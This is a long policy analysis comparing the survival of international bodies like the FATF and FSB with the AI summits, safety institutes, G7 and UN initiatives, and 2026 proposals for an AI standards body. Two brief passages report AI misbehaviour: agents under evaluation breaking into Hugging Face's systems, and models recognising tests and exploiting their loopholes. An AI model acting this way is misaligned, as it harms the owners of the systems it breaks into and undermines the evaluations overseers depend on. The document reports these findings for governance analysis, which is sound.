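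The size of the permanent staff made the biggest difference. In the fuller versions of the model, an organisation with more than 50 staff had between a tenth and a quarter of a smaller one's risk of dying. Only four large organisations in the sample had died, among them the League of Nations, Comecon (the Soviet bloc's economic organisation) and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which lost out to UNESCO in a fast-changing field. Wars between members, falling national income and the decline of a dominant power had no significant effect. Organisations with a narrow purpose grew more vulnerable as they aged.

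They also expected flexible organisations to live longer, but clauses that let members leave or amend the treaty made no measurable difference to how long organisations lasted. This casts some doubt on recommending informal bodies because they adapt easily, though the study didn't test bodies without treaties.

Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations behind the main finding, and most of the other 50 were among the failures. Where published descriptions gave no hint of a sizable staff, Debre and Dijkstra classed the organisation as small, which could exaggerate the link between staff size and survival. They also accept that governments may give large staffs to the organisations they already want to keep.

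The summit bodies suggest that this second problem is serious. The FATF survived its most dangerous years with a handful of staff, the FSB still has fewer than 50, and the missile regime has none. National ministries do most of the work in these bodies, and a count of secretariat staff leaves that work out. A large staff may help an old organisation defend itself, but it can't explain how these bodies survived their early years.

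*The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) identifies 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, although they die at a much lower rate than minor ones.

An organisation can also carry on without achieving much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined 70 organisations meant to promote free trade among their members, year by year from 1948 to 2013. Gray counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and a few other basic facts. An organisation was a "zombie" if it met but its members traded less than predicted. Organisations were alive in about 52% of the yearly observations, zombies in 38% and dead in 10%.

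Organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariat had the freedom to act and they were based somewhere good people were willing to work. Gray measured the appeal of a location by the extra pay that the US State Department gives diplomats posted there. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, for example, has had trouble recruiting senior staff to Georgetown in Guyana, where crime is high. The FATF in Paris and the FSB in Basel have no such trouble, but IPEEC was also in Paris and did not last.

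Trade is a rough measure of what an organisation does, because companies trade for many reasons unrelated to the organisation. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes instead comparing an organisation's meetings and activity with its own past. By that standard, the Nuclear Security Contact Group was in decline by 2020, when it was struggling to find new leaders, though a simple count of living and dead organisations would still have included it among the living.

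### Officials who trust each other

Each of the three best-known explanations of how informal bodies work fits some of these cases but not others. Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American international lawyer, emphasises relationships between officials. She argues that regulators, judges and legislators now deal directly with their foreign counterparts, and that these networks do much of the work people expect of international organisations.

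In *A New World Order*, Slaughter (2004) explains why officials would keep promises that no court enforces. When a small group meets often, its members learn who is competent and who keeps their word. They value their reputation with the others and come to share professional standards. Each has power at home but none over the others. Her clearest example is the Basel Committee, which limited each member to two representatives, met four times a year and relied on monitoring and peer pressure.

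This describes the FATF's evaluations and the missile regime well, and explains why countries work so hard to join. Slaughter thinks the prospect of membership works better than the threat of expulsion, because governments are reluctant to censure each other. The FATF took 33 years to suspend any member, which supports her view.

The Financial Stability Forum is the hardest case for Slaughter's theory. It was small, met regularly and brought together people with similar training and beliefs, which may have made it worse at its job. Nobody is on record as challenging American reassurances about mortgages in March 2007. Trust also cannot explain why tax havens accepted the standard on sharing information in 2009, when G20 leaders were threatening them with sanctions. Slaughter says that nobody could support her claims systematically across so many different networks, and she leaves it to others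 to test them one by one.

### Large markets that set the rules

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, thinks the explanation is power. In a 2007 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound summarising his book *All Politics Is Global*, he argues that the governments with the largest markets, then the United States and the European Union, set the rules that everyone else follows. He calls an agreement among the great powers "a necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global rules on any subject, and says coordination will be incomplete without one.

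Beth Simmons made a narrower argument about finance in 2001. She argued that the dominant financial centre chooses its own rules, and that how they spread depends on whether other countries want to copy them and whether the centre suffers if they don't. Few countries had a commercial reason to copy strict rules on money laundering, and their lax rules hurt the United States, so it put pressure on them through bodies such as the FATF.

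American opposition in 2001 removed the threat behind the first tax campaign, the steel forum achieved little without China, and Britain and the EU put off their trading rules because of American delay. These cases support Drezner. The spread of automatic tax exchange fits his argument less well. The United States never joined, yet most other financial centres did, and foreigners' deposits in them fell. He could reply that some of the money moved to the United States, so the result was incomplete, as he predicted. But the exchange was still much more effective than his word "necessary" implies.

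The claim that great-power agreement is sufficient is weaker than the claim that it is necessary. No great power opposed the DOT Force or IPEEC, and both closed. In finance, the United States and Europe largely agreed on light regulation before 2008. An essay from the European Union Studies Association points out that theories based on power did not anticipate this agreement, because they predicted that a growing European market would challenge American rules. Ann Florini, replying to Drezner in Cato Unbound, wrote that he "badly overstates his case" but has a useful point.

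His theory also explains what the rules contain better than it explains whether the body that wrote them survives. The United States' desire for strict laundering rules does not explain why it wanted a permanent body to monitor them, when it could have pressured countries one at a time.

### Officials avoiding their own legislatures

Charles Roger looks for the answer inside the most powerful countries. In *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (2016), he counts 31 informal bodies in 1975 and 179 in 2005. The usual explanation for this growth is that informal bodies suit modern problems, but Roger thinks the people who negotiate them also have their own interests.

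Independent agencies, such as central banks and securities regulators, prefer informal bodies because they value their autonomy and a treaty would bring in diplomats, lawyers and legislators. Elected politicians tend to prefer treaties, which look impressive and are harder for their successors to abandon, but they settle for an informal body when opponents at home could block a treaty. If governments disagree about the form, the one with the most bargaining power gets its way.

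Roger studied 90 organisations that 25 rich countries founded between 1950 and 2005. He scored each body's negotiators by how independent their institutions were, giving more weight to countries with larger economies. Informal bodies were more likely when independent agencies led the talks, and when politicians in powerful countries faced strong constraints at home. Since the sample contains only rich countries, the results are weak evidence about bodies that also include China or India.

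The FSB fits his argument well, since independent agencies make up much of its membership and a treaty would have needed approval from Congress. The FATF fits less well. In July 1989 the G7 leaders called for ratification of the UN's drug treaty and created the task force in the same list of measures. Domestic politics were the same for the treaty and the task force, so the difference in form more likely came from the tasks. The leaders needed a treaty to commit governments to prosecuting traffickers and a task force to report quickly on banks.

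Roger's theory tries to explain why governments choose informal bodies, and most of the bodies that failed were informal too. The theory could explain survival only indirectly, if agencies defend a forum that gives them freedom at home. Roger also worries that governments may choose informal bodies for their own convenience, on problems that need something stronger. The FSB's inability to act when a large member delays its rules is the sort of result he worries about.

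### How far to trust the comparison

With twelve cases and eight conditions, many explanations could fit the evidence. Three of the five surviving bodies deal with finance or tax, and they have overlapping members and often involve the same ministries. Finance ministries are powerful at home, and banks react quickly to risk. Some of what seems to make a summit body last may therefore be specific to finance.

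Short-lived groups also leave few traces, so failures are undercounted. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni criticises scholars for drawing lessons from a few durable organisations, above all NATO, and paying little attention to alliances that dissolved. The larger data sets correct for this among treaty organisations, but they leave out bodies like the FATF and the FSB.

A data set of which organisations survived would not show which ones succeeded. The Nuclear Security Summits ended after six years, but at least eight of the participating countries got rid of all their weapons-usable material during that time. The steel forum still exists, but the world's excess steel capacity keeps growing.

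## What have the AI summits and the G7 created so far?

Governments have held four AI summits since November 2023, and Switzerland will host a fifth in June 2027. The summits have produced a regular scientific report, a set of promises by AI companies and a network of government institutes that test AI models. None of them reviews governments the way the FATF does. The G7 has worked on AI separately, mainly through the OECD, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel and forum.

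### What each summit left behind

The United Kingdom called the first summit, at Bletchley Park, to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Its declaration had 29 signatories, including the United States and China, by the count in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that eight companies also agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before release. Six months later, three of four leading developers had reportedly not yet given the UK's institute such access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

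South Korea and the United Kingdom chaired the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that only 11 governments signed the summit's declaration and that China was not one of them. Yet Seoul produced more lasting work than any of the other three summits. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and governments with AI safety institutes signed the statement that led to a network of those institutes. It probably helped that most of the 11 governments already agreed with one another.

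According to Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, France "chose to move away from the safety focus" for the Paris summit in February 2025 and promoted open innovation, sustainability and inclusion instead. China signed the declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The United States reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity and the environment, while the United Kingdom wanted more on national security. France also used the summit to launch Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI projects, with an initial $400 million. Because Current AI has its own money, as the Global Fund does, it doesn't need the next summit host to renew it.

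The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration (News On AIR, 2026, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*), and a later count gives 91 (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*). They include the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) reports more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges and $20 billion for technology ventures. This money will go to data centres and companies, and none of it will fund monitoring of the signatories.

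Geneva will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will lead the preparations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs, roughly half the FATF's annual spending. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo reports.

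The AI summits have hosts lined up two years ahead, which is more continuity than the Nuclear Security Summits had at the end. But each host still picks the subject and supplies the staff. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) argue that host-driven agendas and an "ad hoc secretariat" limit the series' long-term influence. They recommend a more durable secretariat, two tracks of participation and separate technical meetings, so that growing public attendance doesn't crowd out work on frontier AI. The difference between the Seoul and New Delhi summits supports their argument, although two summits are not much evidence.

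### A report with one main sponsor

The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared account of what scientists know about AI risks, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has chaired the work since then. The writers published an interim version for Seoul in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second report. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gives technical comments only. The writers have full control of the text and make no policy recommendations.

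The UK government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff there and five at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The FATF also borrows its office, but its members split the costs by formula. A future British government could end the report, or at least force others to find a new home for it, by withdrawing its staff.

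The report has already survived two political changes. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted Bletchley, lost office in July 2024, and the next government kept funding it. The United States backed the first full report but not the second, while China stayed on the panel. The second was still published, partly because a scientific summary requires little of governments and doesn't oblige them to change any laws.

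Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition of the International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the new UN panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs. Two reports with overlapping subjects and the same chair could strengthen each other, but a sponsor looking for savings could decide that one is enough. IPEEC, the energy efficiency partnership, was in a similar position beside the International Energy Agency.

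### Did the companies keep their promises?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the closest thing the summits have to a rule. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records 16 original signatories and a later total of 20. The signatories promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and decide in advance what they would do if a model reached one. In extreme cases, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining all this, and the original 16 were to do so by the Paris summit.

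The promise to publish is the easiest to check. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework for severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories that failed to do what they promised, including all three Chinese ones.

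It is much harder to tell whether the 12 did what their frameworks describe. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave the documents low scores against 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and who is responsible for them. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. They are more critical of the wording, which is often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to judge afterwards whether it followed its framework.

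A company that ignores the commitments faces little beyond criticism, since no summit has set up a body to review them. National law may give them more force. Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into reporting requirements. The FATF's rules gained force in a similar way, when governments and the UN Security Council wrote them into law. If legislators continue to do this with the AI frameworks, the commitments could matter a good deal without further action by the summits.

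### The network of institutes

An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit, and others followed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and bringing in other countries. The description of each area includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so members had promised very little.

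The members started working together quickly. They ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025 and published a third in July 2025. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the February exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

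These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and they did not certify any model as safe. The Australian account of the language test and the UK AI Security Institute's account of the agent test list the same nine participants, which do not include the United States.

The network lost its chair when Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US institute, resigned after President Trump took office in January 2025, and the post stayed empty for months. *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* (Goo, 2025) reports that the members elected Ilott, then director of the UK institute, that July to take over in November. By December the UK institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, and the United Kingdom had become "Network Coordinator", according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a statement from the British technology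 ministry, DSIT. The network has no secretariat like the FATF's to continue the work between chairs, so it relies on whatever staff its members' institutes can spare. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI site, recommends a central secretariat.

The two largest founders, the United Kingdom and the United States, also changed the purpose of their own institutes. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and shifted towards national security, and a few months later the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both countries then wanted to rename the network. Goo reports that the United States suggested replacing "Safety" with "Standards" and the United Kingdom suggested "Security", while Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep the old name. In San Diego in December 2025, the members settled on the International Network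 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025) saw a draft document that called the change a "re-focus" of priorities.

The new name seems to have made the network more useful to Washington. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that runs CAISI, wrote that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

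In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first shared guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is written mainly for independent evaluators outside government. According to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance explains how to decide what a test is for, choose a suitable benchmark, keep settings and scoring comparable, and get the best performance a model is capable of. It also covers record-keeping and common errors. The guidance builds on a NIST document, so American officials had a large influence on it even though they stayed out of two of the joint tests.

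The FATF wrote 40 recommendations in its first nine months, while the network took 20 months to produce one guide. The comparison is a little unfair because bankers already knew how to identify a customer, whereas nobody has a settled way to measure dangerous abilities in AI models. Measuring them is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

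### The G7's two projects

The G7's work on AI began before the AI summits. At a G7 conference in Montreal in December 2018, Canada and France announced plans for an international panel on AI, loosely modelled on the UN's climate panel. The United States resisted the idea at first but joined in May 2020, and the panel opened the next month as the Global Partnership on AI, with 15 members. The OECD supplied the secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported expert groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work.

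The partnership attracted more members but never acquired a task that only it could do. The OECD had its own AI principles and its own committee of governments on AI. In July 2024 the two merged their work inside the OECD under the partnership's name, with 44 members, so governments no longer had two separate bodies to run. Something similar happened to the Global Infrastructure Hub, whose work moved to the World Bank.

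The G7 agreed on 11 guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI in October 2023, as part of the Hiroshima Process, named after the city where G7 leaders had met that May. Under the code, these organisations should find and reduce risks before and after release, report what their systems can and cannot do, and invest in security. Countries outside the G7 can support the process through a Friends Group, which leaders acknowledged in their declaration at the AI Seoul Summit (2024).

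In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies that choose to take part answer the same questions in seven areas, including how they evaluate risks, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first 20 reports came out that spring, from companies including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Japanese telecoms group NTT.

The framework is as close as any AI initiative has come to the questionnaires that FATF members filled in during 1991. But companies write the published reports themselves, and no assessors visit to check them. Companies can leave out awkward details or not report at all. Governments could still reuse the questions if they ever want to make reporting compulsory, and the OECD already runs peer reviews on tax.

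### What the United Nations added

The summits and the G7 depend on governments choosing to take part. The UN is a treaty organisation with nearly every state as a member, so its work on AI doesn't need a new host to volunteer each year. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where each member has one vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution that created them doesn't bind anyone to follow the panel's findings.

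The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and the UN cannot review or change their findings. UN staff provide the secretariat. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July covering seven areas, including the science of AI, jobs, security and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also published a short brief on an incident that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) lists three conditions that had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel warned that stopping this incident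 did not guarantee that people would keep control of more capable agents.

The panel works much faster than older panels of its kind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years for each cycle of reports, partly because governments approve its summaries for policymakers. Governments have no such role on the AI panel. Rich countries opposed giving governments any way to influence it, while developing countries wanted at least a loose link. The article also points out that four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies, and that the founding resolution left the panel's working methods vague because governments could not agree on them.

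The panel's independence protects its findings but gives governments less reason to feel responsible for them. The panel also deliberately makes no policy recommendations in its reports, so governments can ignore its warnings as easily as the Financial Stability Forum's members ignored the Forum's warnings before 2008.

The Dialogue is supposed to connect the science to politics. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew 170 countries, according to *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, by Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a formal channel from the panel into the negotiations, a common safety baseline built from existing texts such as the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, and a fund to help poorer countries attend.

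The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also hold talks on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These talks will feed into a wider UN review in September 2027. The first chairs reported that governments still disagreed about the scope and institutional form of AI governance, so the second session could easily produce only general language.

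### The four tests

| | Renewed by governments that did not found it | Taken up by outsiders | Cost of ignoring it | Survived a powerful member's loss of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Yes, with hosts named to 2028 | 29 signatories in 2023, about 90 in 2026 | None | Yes; the United States refused to sign in 2025 and signed in 2026 |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Yes, by a new British government | Contains no standards to adopt | None | Yes, without American backing |
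| Company commitments | No formal renewal, though four companies joined later | Some legislation uses the frameworks | Criticism, and in a few places the law | Not yet clear |
| Network of institutes | Yes, under a new name | Too early to tell | None | Yes, after dropping "safety" |
| Global Partnership on AI | Yes, by merging with OECD work | Membership grew from 15 to 44, partly through the merger | None | Not clearly tested |
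| Hiroshima Process | Yes, by later G7 presidencies | Friends Group and 20 first reports | None | Not clearly tested |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | Too early to tell | 170 countries attended the first Dialogue | None | Too early to tell |

Most of these initiatives are more durable than a sceptic might have guessed in early 2025, when the United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement and the network had no chair. But they have little authority. Governments and companies that ignore them face almost no consequences, and the summits regained American support with a declaration that asked for little.

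Of what the summits and the G7 have created so far, the network is the closest to a standards body. Its members are public agencies with technical staff. They have tested models together and now have an agreed text that they can revise and extend. They plan to work next on how to evaluate AI agents.

Like the Financial Stability Forum, though, the network has capable agencies but no firm commitments or reviews. Its guide covers how to measure a model but doesn't define what result would make one too dangerous to release. Its members don't examine one another's work, and most of them cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay its release. The network has no permanent staff to keep the work going if the British institute loses interest, as the American one did for a time. China, which signed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, is not a member.

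## Who wants an international standards body for frontier AI, and who opposes one?

In 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies, the Canadian government and more than 20 other national leaders called for international safety standards for frontier AI, most of them through a new body. The US government pressed other G20 members not to create new institutions for AI, and China collected signatures for an organisation of its own. Most of the proposals are a few sentences in a speech or an interview. The proposals differ on which countries would belong and who would examine the models.

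| Who | Proposal | Who would belong | Who would examine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Forum for testing standards and impartial analysis | "Democratic countries", by OpenAI's later account | Not specified |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | US-led coalition and standards body | Democracies, without China | Not specified |
| Canada | "Technology stability board", similar to the FSB | Raised with G7 and other G20 countries | The board, before release |
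| More than 20 leaders, including Finland's and Norway's | Mandatory tests, shared incident reports, possibly a UN-backed institution | Potentially all UN members | Not specified |
| United States | National policies and no new G20 bodies | No new body | Federal agencies, if companies agree |
| China | World AI Cooperation Organization | Any country; 29 have signed | Its stated purpose is cooperation on innovation |

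### The lunch at Évian

France invited AI executives to a working lunch with the G7 leaders on 17 June 2026, the last day of their summit at Évian. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), Altman spoke first and told the leaders that companies like his should not shape the technology alone. He asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide expert and impartial analysis of what models can do, and give governments a place to cooperate.

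Amodei and Hassabis wanted a coalition led by the United States. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei proposed that its members coordinate limits on chip exports to China, agree on who gets access to the most powerful models, and work together against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. A source quoted in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) said that Amodei wanted to exclude China. Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies.

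Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, so it can fine them or bar them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An American AI body could work the same way if Congress required companies to join. An international body would need other countries to write its standards into their own laws, or to trust the American body's judgement.

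The companies have a commercial reason to want common standards, because a model that has to pass a different test in every country costs more to sell. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Common standards would also protect a careful company from rivals that save time by skipping tests. Voluntary promises have not provided this protection, since several signatories of the Seoul commitments never published the safety frameworks they had promised.

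The other governments at the lunch had just learned how easily they could lose access to American models. On 12 June the United States, citing national security, had imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, told reporters it was a "good thing" that American officials saw frontier models as potentially dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist". OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that shared standards could help ensure "continued access to the frontier models". So American allies had reason to want a standards body, since it might make the models safer and give Washington less reason to cut off their access.

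Lehane, whose company's chief executive had proposed a US-led forum for democracies, also said that there was "a coalescing" around the idea, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, was vaguer, telling the Associated Press that "the consensus was we need something". President Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said that "we have to be careful" with AI, but did not endorse a new body.

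The lunch produced no agreement, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported no binding commitments. None of the nine declarations the leaders adopted at Évian mentioned even the Hiroshima Process, the G7's own code for AI developers, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Ministers had updated the code's reporting framework the month before.

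Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that governments should accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. Otherwise, he argues, the companies would write technical rules for their own convenience, and governments could appear to be doing something. He also wants the standards to cover how companies treat competitors and customers, which would make them much harder to agree on.

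Wheeler's precedents are the FATF and the Basel Committee, which he thinks show that formally voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice. The FATF is a good example. The Basel Committee is a weaker one, as the unfinished American rules show. (Wheeler also dates the committee to the 2008 crisis, but central bank governors created it in 1974.)

### Canada's technology stability board

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board (FSB) during the Évian lunch, an OpenAI official told reporters, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, which explains his choice of model. He was also open to American leadership of the forum. In mid-September he said that a global "technology stability" body along the lines of the FSB would make sense.

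On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts that day and had spoken to other G20 countries about AI safety the previous Friday. The board would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). It is unclear from the report whether the board would run the tests or only decide which models need them.

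The idea predates the Canadian proposal. In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "geotechnology stability board" in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI Power Paradox*. They also modeled their board on the FSB, and they wanted experts to run it because they expected AI to change too quickly for treaty negotiations to keep up.

An AI standards body modeled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB) has several attractions. Governments could start one without a treaty, as they did with the FSB in 2009, and leave enforcement to national agencies. It could include China, which has three seats on the FSB. The FSB's chair has also asked governments to support the safe release of frontier models.

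But the FSB leaves national supervisors to examine individual banks. If Solomon's board tested models itself, it would go further than the FSB and would need technical staff and access to unreleased products. If it left the testing to its members, it would depend on national agencies, most of which have no power to demand access to a model.

Carney raised the subject with China at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November. He met President Xi Jinping on 17 November. The Canadian government's summary of the meeting says they agreed to strengthen cooperation on AI but names no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). In a speech the next day, Carney cited dangers to the economy, biological security, democracy and human dignity, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global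 governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026).

At the summit, Carney reportedly proposed methods for monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. Both are more modest than tests before release, and China could accept them without letting foreigners inspect its models. Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired APEC's preparatory meetings, said members had reached an important consensus on AI and were focusing on its safe deployment, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

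If Canada keeps working through the G7, it will soon need a reluctant host. The United States takes over the presidency in 2027.

### The leaders who look to the UN

The day Solomon described his board, more than 20 leaders, including those of Finland and Norway, asked for stronger measures: mandatory safety tests for frontier models, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution to set the standards, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). None of the company proposals at Évian would have made tests mandatory.

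António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global system to govern AI when he opened the UN's first Dialogue on the subject in July. He warned against letting the world "vibe-code" its future, a term for describing software to an AI and accepting whatever it writes.

The best argument for the UN is that very few countries make the technology, but people everywhere could suffer if a dangerous model escaped control. Tanner and colleagues report figures from the UN's scientific panel that put the United States' share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and China's at about 15%. A club of producers would be writing rules for a risk that other countries share. The FATF also began as a club and has spent decades answering complaints about it.

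The UN route could disappoint people who care most about safety. The Dialogue's organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions during the UN's consultations. Most groups, such as companies, academics and charities, ranked safety first, but governments ranked capacity-building first (help with skills, computers and access). A body that answers to 193 governments might therefore spend most of its effort on capacity-building.

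Time is also short, because the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. Experts at a closed discussion in July, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, doubted that the General Assembly's autumn meeting would achieve much unless the United States and China first agreed on something specific. Their examples were responses to incidents with open-weight models (which anyone can download) and the reporting of AI risks to the financial system.

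### The American case against new bodies

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said at the New Delhi summit in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. He argued that people would gain little from AI if they had to get it through "bureaucracies and centralised control".

Kratsios made a fuller case in September, when G20 ministers met at Chapel Hill, North Carolina. He argued that governments should not treat every new technology "as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". An agency that already regulates medicines or aircraft knows what can go wrong in its field and has powers to act, so it can judge AI there better than a new body could. Rules can also do harm that is easy to overlook, since delaying a medical tool leaves some patients untreated. These are serious arguments about AI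 in hospitals or cars, but they apply less well to a general-purpose model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, because no existing agency is clearly responsible for checking such a model before release.

The United States had commercial reasons too. Rozen and Whittington reported for Reuters that the American goals largely matched those of the biggest AI companies, which want less regulation or a say in writing it. Vivek Chilukuri, of the Center for a New American Security, told them that Chinese competition had made it more urgent for the administration to keep other countries using American technology. But the companies disagreed with one another. Hassabis asked the ministers to set up safety tests, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued against restrictions on open-weight models.

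Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press G20 members not to set up new regulatory bodies for AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, thinks the request was effective because it concerned procedure. The United States did not have to win an argument about what the rules should be if countries had no forum for writing them. Canada signalled that it would push for more attention to safety and public trust.

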